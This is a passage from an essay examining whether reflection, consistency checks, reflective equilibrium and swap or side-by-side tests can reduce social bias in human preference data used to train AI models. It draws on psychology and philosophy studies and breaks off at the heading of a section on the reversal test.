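In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised this to at most 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they still missed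 most of them.

Participants then explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they could not have described the original decision. Others fitted only the face the participant had originally chosen. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

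Choosing a face is a matter of taste, and people may not care much about the answer. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly swapped the jams and teas that shoppers had chosen. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral views, which ought to be harder to reverse. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements, either general principles or current controversies, on a scale from 1 to 9. A slip of paper with some of the statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard and peeled off, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed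 that it should be permitted.

When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, they noticed about a third of the reversed principles and about half of the reversed controversies. Overall, 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, clearly enough that three raters who did not know the original answer all agreed on which view was being argued. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

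Participants were more likely to notice a reversal the more firmly they had agreed or disagreed with the particular statement, although they still missed 31% of reversals of the most extreme answers. People often hold social norms firmly, so an annotator who is certain that mothers should stay close to home might well object if shown the opposite answer as their own. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence about the reasons people give than about how easily they would abandon a norm.

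Some participants in choice blindness experiments may notice a swap but be too polite to mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that these experiments count a swap as undetected whenever the participant doesn't mention it. They repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and participants often failed to report mismatches they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than earlier studies suggested and are merely reluctant to speak up.

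That is good news about self-knowledge, but it doesn't make the reasons more trustworthy. A person who notices the swap and says nothing still knowingly gives a reason for an option they rejected. A developer who reads only the written explanation can't tell whether the person noticed.

### Swapped choices in AI annotation

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to preference data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from a dataset Anthropic released. On some trials, participants next saw the reply they had chosen and were asked to justify it. On four trials each, they instead saw the rejected reply under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

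In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The justification page then showed a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Such clear inventions were less common than one might infer from the 9%. Wu had several language models sort the justifications by content, then checked the results by hand.

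| What the justification drew on | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted reply | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In the swapped trials, more people gave reasons that fitted their real choice than reasons that fitted the substitute. Some of the first group may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, as Grassi and colleagues would expect, and others may have remembered why they chose without noticing that the text had changed. Another third wrote remarks that would fit almost any reply, such as "Good response. I like it". Only the 42 justifications that drew on the substituted reply contain a reason that cannot have produced the choice.

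Wu's set-up also made swaps easy to miss. Participants had seen each text only once, and the justification page showed only one reply. Many annotation tools keep both on the screen. The replies also often differed little in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many choices may have been close to random.

The study did not measure social bias. Wu did not vary the sex or race of anyone in the conversations, and 50 participants are too few to compare groups. The finding that 91% of swaps passed without objection bears on the narrower question of whether people who explain a choice are reporting what led to it, and can't be used to estimate how often biased judgements survive reflection.

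The evidence on that narrower matter is fairly strong. Wu found that justifications of swapped choices were as long as justifications of real choices and took as long to write. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps anything, so every reason fits the chosen reply, and a developer can't tell from the text whether a reason is an accurate report or was composed a moment ago. An annotator who writes "better for the children" has shown that they can find a respectable reason for refusal, but has given only slight evidence that this reason, and not the norm, made them choose it. One of several remedies Wu suggests is to have annotators state their criteria before they choose.

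### Kornblith's two objections

Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers greatly overvalue reflection. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) separates two arguments in Kornblith's work.

Kornblith thinks that people can correct a belief by reflecting on it only if they can tell what it is based on, and psychology suggests that they often can't. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship, and nobody mentioned position.

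Ambardekar illustrates the danger with a character called Bad Detective, who hates people of the butler's race and believes the butler is a murderer. Before filing a report, he asks himself whether he has good reasons for this belief. He finds some circumstantial evidence, decides it is enough, and files the report with a clearer conscience. Reflection has given him a second false belief, that his first one rests on the evidence.

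But people don't always have to know why they hold a belief to correct it. Good Detective also suspects the butler and knows no more about his own motives. He asks whether the butler did it rather than why he believes it, goes through the evidence again, and finds that the butler's employer planted some of it. Ambardekar calls this forward-looking reflection, and it is good advice. An annotator can ask how young children fare when a parent travels instead of wondering whether sexism influenced the choice.

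Ambardekar offers the story only as proof that such reflection can succeed, without claiming that it often does. The planted evidence is enough to explain Good Detective's mistake, so the story doesn't show that a fresh look helps in the hardest case, where someone's prejudice affects how they read the evidence. Forward-looking reflection also needs evidence, which an annotator can find on how children cope but can hardly find on whether a mother owes her children more than a father does.

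Kornblith also argues that even when people do go back over the evidence, it seldom changes their minds for the better. They remember the evidence that supports what they already believe and examine contrary evidence more harshly, so reflection becomes what Kornblith calls an exercise in "self-congratulation". Ambardekar accepts this picture of solitary reflection for the sake of argument, and bases his defence on what happens when people reflect together.

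### Philosophers asked to reflect

In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested people who reflect on moral judgements for a living. They presented moral scenarios in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. One scenario involved pushing a person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and another involved switching the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

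The order of the questions also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This principle would justify treating the two trolley cases differently. Some philosophers apparently fitted the principle to the judgements they had just made, which depended partly on the order of the questions. A principle adopted this way gives the original judgement no independent support, even if it explains that judgement well.

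In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added an instruction to reflect. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. The order effects were just as large with the wait as without. So were the effects of wording in a scenario about an epidemic, where people tend to choose the safe option when outcomes are described as lives saved and to gamble when they are described as deaths. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on the issue, did no better.

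Reflection may have helped little because each participant saw the scenarios in only one order and couldn't tell from their own answers what they would have said in the other. This is a better explanation than the short compulsory wait. Longer reflection might have helped more, but the philosophers who claimed expertise had presumably already thought about these cases at length. An annotator who sees only the question about a mother has the same problem as the participants, because they can't see the double standard without comparing their answer with the one they would have given about a father.

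The result is more worrying because order effects are easier to disown than social norms. Nobody defends the view that the order of two questions affects what is right, so anyone who detected the influence would disown it. But some people defend the norm about mothers, and an annotator who detected its influence might decide it was good.

### When reflection helps

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported more encouraging results in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). In one experiment, some participants solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers before they judged a set of moral dilemmas, and others solved them afterwards. In a typical puzzle, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the participant has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants who had just done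 the puzzles were more willing to accept the utilitarian choice of harming one person to save several. This suggests that a reflective frame of mind can change moral judgements, but only someone who already thinks the utilitarian answers are right would count the change as an improvement.

Their other experiment avoids some of this difficulty because it compared a strong argument with a weak one. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and using contraception, and then read one of two arguments defending the couple. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it leads to birth defects, so the disgust is no reason to condemn an act that can't lead to pregnancy. The weak one was that the act adds to the amount of love in the world. Participants who answered immediately gave similar judgements whichever argument they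 had read. Those who had to think for two minutes judged the couple less harshly after the strong argument than after the weak one.

A useful check should work like this, changing people's judgements only when the reasons are good. But the experimenters supplied the argument, and an annotator who reflects alone may never think of the objection to the norm. The finding is also uncertain, because two replications published by Jan Herec and colleagues in 2022, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, did not clearly reproduce the original results.

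Bence Bago and Wim De Neys raised a further doubt in 2019. They had people answer moral dilemmas twice, first under time pressure while doing a distracting memory task, then with as much time as they wanted. Most of those who finally accepted sacrificing one person to save several had already given that answer in the hurried round. Extra thought mostly left people's answers unchanged, which is equally compatible with Kornblith's view and with the view that their quick judgements were sound.

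*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence on rereading by people who label data for AI. In the study, 300 people judged which of two replies was more helpful, with three people judging each of 1,000 comparisons. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the mouse's path recorded what they read and in what order. Annotators went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials. Those who agreed with one another reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two replies more often and read slightly more slowly.

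The study can't establish that a second look improves judgement, because De Langis and colleagues observed who reread and did not assign anyone to do it. Easier comparisons may have produced both the agreement and the quick confirming glance. Annotators reread the reply they went on to choose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% finished with the reply they chose. De Langis and colleagues describe this as a final confirmation check, and it looks more like annotators were confirming a choice they had already made than searching for a mistake.

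Even if rereading did make annotators agree more, it could also make them less accurate. Two annotators who each choose refusal with probability p, independently of each other, agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Suppose that refusal is the worse advice, and that the norm leads 60% of annotators to choose it at first sight. Any two of them then agree 52% of the time. If some annotators remember what everyone says about mothers when they look again, and the 60% rises to 70%, agreement rises to 58%, close to the 59% that de Langis and colleagues observed across all their comparisons. But the share of annotators who choose the better advice falls from 40% to 30%.

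## Consistency and reflective equilibrium

A developer can also check each annotator for two kinds of consistency. The first check is to ask the same question twice, perhaps in different words, and compare the answers. The second is to see whether the annotator's answers to different questions fit together and fit what the annotator believes about the world. An annotator can pass one check and fail the other. For example, someone who tells every mother to refuse a job with long trips, and every father to accept it, gives the same answers each time even if nothing else they believe justifies the difference.

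### Asking the same question twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people asked the same survey question at different times gave almost random answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data may contain many answers like these.

The researchers examined two datasets. PRISM contains the scores people gave to AI replies during conversations, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Both use scales that run to 100. The researchers used a program that compares the meanings of sentences to find similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%)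 were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

These figures depend heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a wider pool of about 44,000 similar pairs from PRISM, roughly 55% were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and just three ask for the same thing in different words. In the other four, the researchers thought one request was worse, for instance because it targeted younger children, so a gap of 15 points could be the right response. For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

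The most extreme case involved two wordings of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. About a quarter of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two wordings, and nearly as many did so for two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software. The average for the software question hardly moved (48 and 49) because the changes mostly cancelled out, as random noise does. But rewording the reactor request lowered its average from 80 to 65, and hiring more annotators would not have corrected that shift.

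### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same message. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
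| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 |

A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference to report. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a neutral answer can seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a lapse of attention. In the last type, the person cares about the question but hasn't made up their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and address artifacts by fixing the task or screening annotators. They would train models on genuine preferences, using methods that allow for disagreement.

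The sorting relies on the researchers' sense of which preferences are plausible. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they could think of no reason to score it so differently. One possible reason is that PRISM participants often scored several models' replies side by side, so a plain greeting could look poor next to a warmer one and excellent next to a garbled one. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, too few to show the stability of judgements like the one about the travelling mother. If an annotator's answer about her changed from week to week, it would probably count as constructed, since her career and her children's routine both matter and either might come to mind first.

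### Are consistent annotators more accurate?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators are more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. This may be because careful people recognise harm that careless people miss, but the correlation alone doesn't show that.

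The finding uses a different measure of inconsistency, however, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded questions. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

where the random sets contain as many ratings as the theme does. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates requests on the same theme alike. The researchers treat this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But requests on the same theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are.

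Suppose two annotators each rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly six mothers should turn down a job. One follows the norm about mothers and answers 90 every time. The other considers each family's circumstances and answers 20 for three mothers and 80 for the other three, so these ratings have a variance of 900. If random sets of each annotator's ratings also have an average variance of 900, the ratio of the first variance to the second is 0 for the first annotator and 1 for the second. By this measure, the prejudiced annotator appears to have firm preferences and the careful one none.

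The correlation has at least two explanations. Lenient annotators may be unreliable, or they may draw distinctions within a theme while stricter annotators condemn all of it. The study has no independent standard of harm for deciding between these explanations.

The same problem affects its most striking result, that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix's simulation of five-annotator panels, 17 verdicts changed when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 is about 11% of them, and the 18.6% figure seems to add the two counts together. Even 11% matters to a developer who relies on small panels. But the reversals show only that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, and the data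 don't show which verdict was right.

Asking the same question twice has a similar limitation. If the two answers are independent, they match 82% of the time for someone who picks the better option 90% of the time, and just as often for someone who picks it only 10% of the time.

Keeping only the judgements that people repeat removes some noise. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 judgements are reliable, 300 are biased and 200 are coin tosses by people with no opinion. If people repeat 90% of the reliable judgements, 90% of the biased ones and half of the coin tosses, 450, 270 and 100 remain. The reliable share rises from 50% to 55% and the biased share from 30% to 33%, so there are still five reliable judgements for every three biased ones.

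Consistency checks would reveal some biases. An annotator who rejected the norm about mothers years ago but is still influenced by it may recommend refusal when tired and not when alert, and the developer could then ask them which answer they stand by. An annotator who holds the norm firmly will give the same answer both times, so the check would miss the bias. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency checks miss some problems, such as annotators who each apply their own stable interpretation of "helpful", and that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency improves reward models. For the basic check, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that the lower rate would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

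### Narrow reflective equilibrium

The researchers also propose comparing a person's answers to different questions that involve the same value. Philosophers have developed this idea much further. Nelson Goodman, writing about logic in 1955, observed that people amend a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. The rules and inferences justify each other once they agree. Drawing partly on Goodman, Rawls proposed that people test principles of justice against their judgements in the same way, and he called the resulting agreement reflective equilibrium.

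In the narrow version, a person starts with the judgements that survive Rawls's filters and looks for a principle that explains them and extends to new cases. When the principle conflicts with a judgement, the person adjusts one or the other, until no conflicts remain. This version permits only minor changes to the original judgements, so the person ends up with a tidier account of what they already thought.

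Two annotators might arrive at the following sets of views.

| | Traditional set | Egalitarian set |
|---|---|---|
| A mother of young children is offered a job with long trips | She should refuse | She may accept |
| A father in the same position is offered the job | He may accept | He may accept |
| A father wants to work part-time to look after the children | He should keep his full-time job | He may go part-time |
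| Principle | Mothers should care for young children and fathers should provide for them | Parents may divide paid work and child care in any way that works for the family |
| Supporting belief | Young children do badly without their mother for a week but manage without their father | Young children manage well with either parent if that parent regularly looks after them |

The first four rows of each column form a narrow equilibrium. Each principle yields all three verdicts, both sets are consistent, and the principles are about equally simple. Coherence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one set to the other, and demanding more consistency wouldn't help.

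### What a background fact can change

Rawls thought that moral philosophy needed a wide reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels set out the idea in more detail in 1979. To reach it, a person considers rival principles as well as their own, along with the arguments for and against each. They also use background theories, such as what psychologists know about children or what sociologists know about families. They may revise anything, including judgements they felt sure of. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process, because it would ideally cover every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

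The last row of the table now matters. Suppose good research finds that young children cope equally well with a week away from either parent, provided the parent at home regularly looks after them. This finding agrees with the egalitarian annotator's supporting belief and contradicts the traditional annotator's, so the sets are no longer equally coherent.

The traditional annotator can give up the verdict about the mother, and probably the principle with it. They can look for faults in the research, though they would have to apply the same standards to studies they like. Or they can keep the principle and drop the reason for it, insisting that mothers owe their children this care whatever the children need. This removes the contradiction but leaves the principle without support.

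They might look for new support in the idea that women are naturally suited to caring for children. Under what Daniels called the independence constraint, a background theory adds support to a principle only if the person has grounds for the theory other than the judgements that already support the principle. If the annotator believes in women's natural suitability only because it seems to them that mothers belong at home, the belief adds no support. Likewise, if the egalitarian annotator believed that children manage well with either parent only because they favoured equality, that belief gave their principle no extra support until the research arrived.

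The research could undermine the traditional set only because the annotator had defended it with a factual claim. It would not have contradicted someone who had always held that mothers simply owe more.

### Brandt's objection

Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs more coherent does not justify them unless some are already credible for another reason. He thought a firm moral conviction starts out no more credible than fiction, and asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?"

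A simple model shows the force of this. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and that n independent judgements all favour the same one. If each judgement has probability p of being right, the shared answer is right with probability

pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

If five independent judgements agree and each is 60% likely to be right, the chance that they are right is about 88%. If each is 50% likely to be right, the chance stays at 50% however many agree. If each is only 40% likely to be right, as might happen when a norm has distorted all five, the chance falls to about 12%. Agreement strengthens whatever tendency the judgements already have, including a tendency to be wrong. One person's moral judgements are also far from independent, since they largely come from the same upbringing, so even when each is more likely right than wrong, their agreement adds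 less than this calculation implies.

Some philosophers reply that coherent sets of beliefs make moral claims true, so there is no independent truth that those beliefs could fail to match. On this view, if both annotators are in equilibrium, the mother should refuse the job according to one set of truths and may accept it according to another. Accepting this view means giving up on separating biased judgements from reliable ones.

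Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), defends the starting points instead. Removing obvious distortions may bring judgements closer to the truth, so the fact that someone still believes a moral claim after careful reflection is some evidence for it. Knight admits this evidence is weak but argues that it can be decisive where neither side has anything better. This may be enough to answer a sceptic who thinks moral convictions count for nothing, but it doesn't help with the two annotators, because each set has a sincere and careful believer. Knight imagines a similar case, two contradictory but equally coherent packages of beliefs, and concludes that the package a person accepts after full consideration is the one justified for that person. This doesn't tell a developer who employs both annotators which set to choose.

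The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium, also by Knight, replies that Brandt's objection neglects the process of reaching equilibrium. Someone who has considered many principles and arguments usually has a more credible view than someone who has considered few and contradicts themselves. That seems right for errors that arguments can expose. But if a person's initial views share a bias, that bias also affects how they assess the arguments.

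Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, largely concede Brandt's point. They suggest that considered judgements need some credibility of their own, which coherence can amplify. This matches the case in which p is 60%. They also acknowledge that people may be wrong about whether their starting points are credible. Their example is someone who thinks one job candidate is better than another because of an unconscious prejudice. The judgement fits with everything else the person believes, including the belief that they are not prejudiced.

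One bad starting judgement does more damage when the person's other beliefs support it. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who starts out convinced that people must occasionally kill at random and still believes it in reflective equilibrium. Yuri Cath replied that a single perverse judgement would normally conflict with the person's other beliefs and be dropped, so keeping it would take a whole set of bad beliefs. This is a good reply about random killing, which hardly anybody defends. The norm about mothers is different, because a society that holds it also gives people beliefs about children, nature and duty that fit with it.

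Knight thinks that wide equilibrium can still expose such a norm, because the person has to compare their views with those of people in other societies, try to explain the differences, and consider theories about how upbringing shapes belief. Knight grants that some people will keep a prejudice in rationalised form, and says that no other method of moral justification can guarantee that they won't. This is a fair defence of reflective equilibrium against its competitors, but it doesn't show how many biased judgements would survive.

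Kauppinen and Hirvelä end by suggesting that even if reflective equilibrium may not make a belief likely to be true, it helps people understand their own moral views, because they can say why they hold them and what would change their answer. This is also useful for checking preference data. A click on a reply gives the developer nothing to test, but an annotator who has also worked out the left-hand column of the table has stated a claim about young children that other people can check, even if the annotator never doubts it.

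### Whose judgements are "ours"?

Philosophers usually say that reflective equilibrium starts from "our" considered judgements. Margaret Urban Walker objects that saying "our" obscures the choice of whose judgements to start from. The philosophers who use the word have mostly come from a small and fairly privileged part of society, but they write as though they were reporting what any competent person would think. People who disagree then seem confused, when they may have noticed something that the philosophers' social position kept the philosophers from seeing. If the people who choose the starting judgements all hold the traditional view of mothers, the egalitarian verdicts may never be considered.

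Rawls is open to this objection. He wrote that, for the purposes of *A Theory of Justice*, only the views of the reader and the author counted, and that other people's opinions served only "to clear our own heads". One could reply that he was inviting each reader to run the process for themselves, and that a reader who disagrees can reach a different equilibrium. Rawls would then avoid speaking for other people, but he would also give them no reason to accept his result.

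Knight asks more of the individual, who should find out how others judge and why, and seek out experiences that make up for the limits of their upbringing. A white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. The individual still makes the final decision, because a society's shared opinions may result from error or from the power of some groups over others. An annotator who followed this advice when judging the travelling mother would need much longer than ten minutes. They would also judge what they learned by their existing standards, and could decide that mothers who travel for work had neglected their children.

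Other philosophers collect judgements from the public. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit revised their theory of disadvantage in response to interviews with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. This answers more of Walker's objection, since people with direct experience can change the theory. The researchers still choose whom to interview and which answers justify a revision, much as a developer chooses the annotators and decides what to do with their votes.

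### Reflective equilibrium as a model for AI alignment

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) proposes that developers treat alignment as a search for wide reflective equilibrium. Brophy's main example is constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model that applies the same principles then compares replies in place of human annotators.

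Brophy compares the raw text from which a model first learns to a person's unfiltered intuitions, and annotators' preference data to considered judgements. The constitution and the habits the model acquires in training correspond to moral principles. Ethical theory, law and psychology supply the background theories. Mutual adjustment corresponds to rounds of further training and to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour so that developers can correct it.

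Brophy's main criticism is that developers change the model to fit the constitution but don't let difficult cases change the constitution. Suppose the constitution tells the model to give the advice most parents would consider responsible, and the model therefore urges mothers to refuse the job and fathers to take it. Developers who treated the principle as fixed would see nothing to correct. Under Brophy's proposal, reviewers who found the difference unfair could rewrite the principle. Brophy also suggests using software to score how far a model's judgements contradict its principles and background theories, and having people review the constitution when contradictions persist.

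Letting cases correct principles is sensible and doesn't depend on the rest of the analogy, which is weaker. Collecting preference data carefully doesn't turn them into considered judgements. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 contributed to PRISM, and ordinary annotation doesn't require people to be calm or to have thought about the question. Training adjusts the model to fit the annotators' choices, but it doesn't resemble a person changing their mind, because the annotators never learn that a principle or a fact counts against what they chose.

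Brophy's comparison also includes the constitution as both a principle and a background theory, and early drafts of it among the considered judgements. Testing a constitution against itself breaks Daniels's independence constraint. Brophy recognises part of this problem, noting that a constitution comes from the developer and lacks the independent support that background theories need.

Brophy lists further differences: language models have no moral beliefs to revise, so the developers do any genuine reflecting, and companies usually want acceptable behaviour more than justified principles. The first difference matters less than it may seem, because a group of people can seek an equilibrium about how a tool should behave without the tool taking part. The second is more serious, because a company that wants to avoid complaints has little reason to question a norm that most of its customers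 share.

The proposed coherence score would also have Brandt's problem. If the annotators, the constitution's writers and the model's training text all reflect the traditional view of mothers, there will be no contradictions for the score to detect. As a remedy, Brophy proposes drawing on a wide range of background theories, including research on bias, and involving people from many groups. This might work, as the research on young children did in the example, but Brophy offers a framework and reports no experiments.

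AI models might also help people reach equilibrium. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that models could compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out conflicting judgements. An annotator could give a model the verdicts about the mother and the father and ask what would justify the difference. But Neuman warns that models may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". A model might tell the annotator that mothers and fathers simply contribute to family life in different ways, and the annotator might accept this and keep both verdicts.

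## Changing the case or fixing the criteria first

Each philosopher in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments saw the cases in only one order, but a developer can give annotators the comparison those philosophers lacked. The developer can change a detail of the case, show two cases together, or have annotators state their criteria before they learn whom the case concerns. An annotator reflecting alone would probably not think to do any of this.

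### Swapping the mother for a father

In a swap test, the developer changes one feature that should make no difference, and the annotator judges the case again. For the travelling mother, the developer replaces "mother" with "father" and keeps the children's ages, the salary and the length of the trips the same.

The developer can show both versions to the same annotator or give each version to a different group. An annotator who sees both can notice a double standard and reconsider, but may also guess the purpose of the test and give matching answers to look fair. Annotators who see only one version can't match their answers in this way, but then the developer can't ask any of them to explain a difference between the groups' answers.

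Suppose 70 of 100 annotators tell the mother to refuse, and 40 of another 100 tell the father to refuse. The gap is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If each person has a settled answer to each version, the parent's sex changes the answer of at least 30% of people. The true figure could be 40%, for example, if 35% would tell only the mother to refuse and 5% only the father.

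Like Sidgwick's consistency test, a swap can reveal a conflict without showing which answer to change. Suppose taking the job is the better choice for both parents. An annotator who tells only the mother to refuse has made one mistake in two verdicts. If they then decide that both parents should accept, they make no mistakes, but if they decide that both should refuse, they make two. The expected number of mistakes is 2(1 − d), where d is the probability that they move to the better answer. This is lower than one only if d is above a half. Annotators who resolved the conflict by tossing a coin would therefore become consistent but, on average, no more accurate.

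The verdict about the father may be biased too. The tradition that expects mothers to stay at home also expects fathers to provide, so the annotator may have been too quick to say that he should go.

Some differences in judgement are justified. A mother who is breastfeeding a two-month-old has a reason to refuse long trips that the father doesn't have. Changing one word can also change what people assume about the rest of the case. Annotators who read about a father may assume that the children's mother already does most of the care, while those who read about a mother may not assume this of the father. Both answers could then be right for the families the annotators imagined. The developer can check this by adding to both versions that the other parent has always done half the child care and will be at home during the trips. If the gap disappears, the assumption probably explains it. If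 it remains, the annotators need some other justification.

The test also works only if somebody suspects the right feature. Swapping the parent's sex won't reveal a prejudice against people with a particular accent or religion. Ten features with two values each require only ten single swaps, but there are 1,024 combinations, and a norm may apply to only a few of them, such as married mothers with well-paid husbands. A reward model could score every version, but human annotators would soon get tired and recognise the pattern. An annotator who disapproves of ambition in any parent would pass the test, because they would tell both the mother and the father to refuse.

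### Judging two people side by side

Showing both cases at once makes a double standard easier to notice. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested whether this reduces reliance on gender stereotypes. Some of the 654 participants, all American college students, acted as employees and did two rounds of a task, either adding sets of five two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters.

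The employers were 554 people, some of whom had also been employees. They saw the sex and first-round score of either one employee or a man and a woman. They could pick an employee they had seen or take one at random from the pool, and they earned a dollar for each correct answer their employee gave in the second round. The average first-round score was 10, and the employees they saw had scored either 9 or 10.

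| Employee | Chosen when shown alone | Chosen when shown side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

The other 40% of employers who saw this pair took a random employee. Men and women did about equally well on both tasks, and first-round scores predicted second-round scores. Favouring the weaker man was therefore a mistake even for an employer who cared only about money. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who judged one person at a time chose a below-average employee, compared with about 8% of those who judged two together.

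Bohnet and colleagues suggest two explanations. Comparing people may encourage employers to reason instead of relying on a stereotype. The second person also provides information, since a woman who outscores a man is some evidence against the belief that men are better at maths. In a smaller experiment, employers saw the employee's second-round score in advance, and 35% chose the man and 41% chose the woman. This suggests that mistaken beliefs, rather than a dislike of hiring women for maths, caused the original bias.

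The evidence that side-by-side judgement makes people focus more on performance is stronger than the evidence that it makes them ignore sex. When the researchers tested for both changes in the same analysis, only the increased focus on performance was statistically significant. One candidate in every pair also had a higher score, so employers always had an easy way to choose. The experiment can't show what they would have done with two equal candidates or with no scores.

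Side-by-side judgement isn't always better, either. Bohnet and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw one serving of ice cream at a time would pay more for a small portion overflowing a tiny cup than for a larger portion in a half-empty one. People who saw both preferred the larger portion, which seems sensible. But in a 1992 study by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White, people who judged one settlement at a time preferred an equal split of a smaller sum. When they compared the settlements, most preferred an unequal split that gave both parties more. Someone who cares about equality could reasonably think that the comparison made money too prominent.

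AI annotators already compare two replies side by side, but they usually see only one user's message. This helps them spot differences between the replies, not differences in how they treat mothers and fathers. To expose those, a developer would have to show both parents' messages together. Even then, annotators might see the double standard clearly and not know how to resolve it, because there are no scores for how well each parent's children will cope.

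### The reversal test

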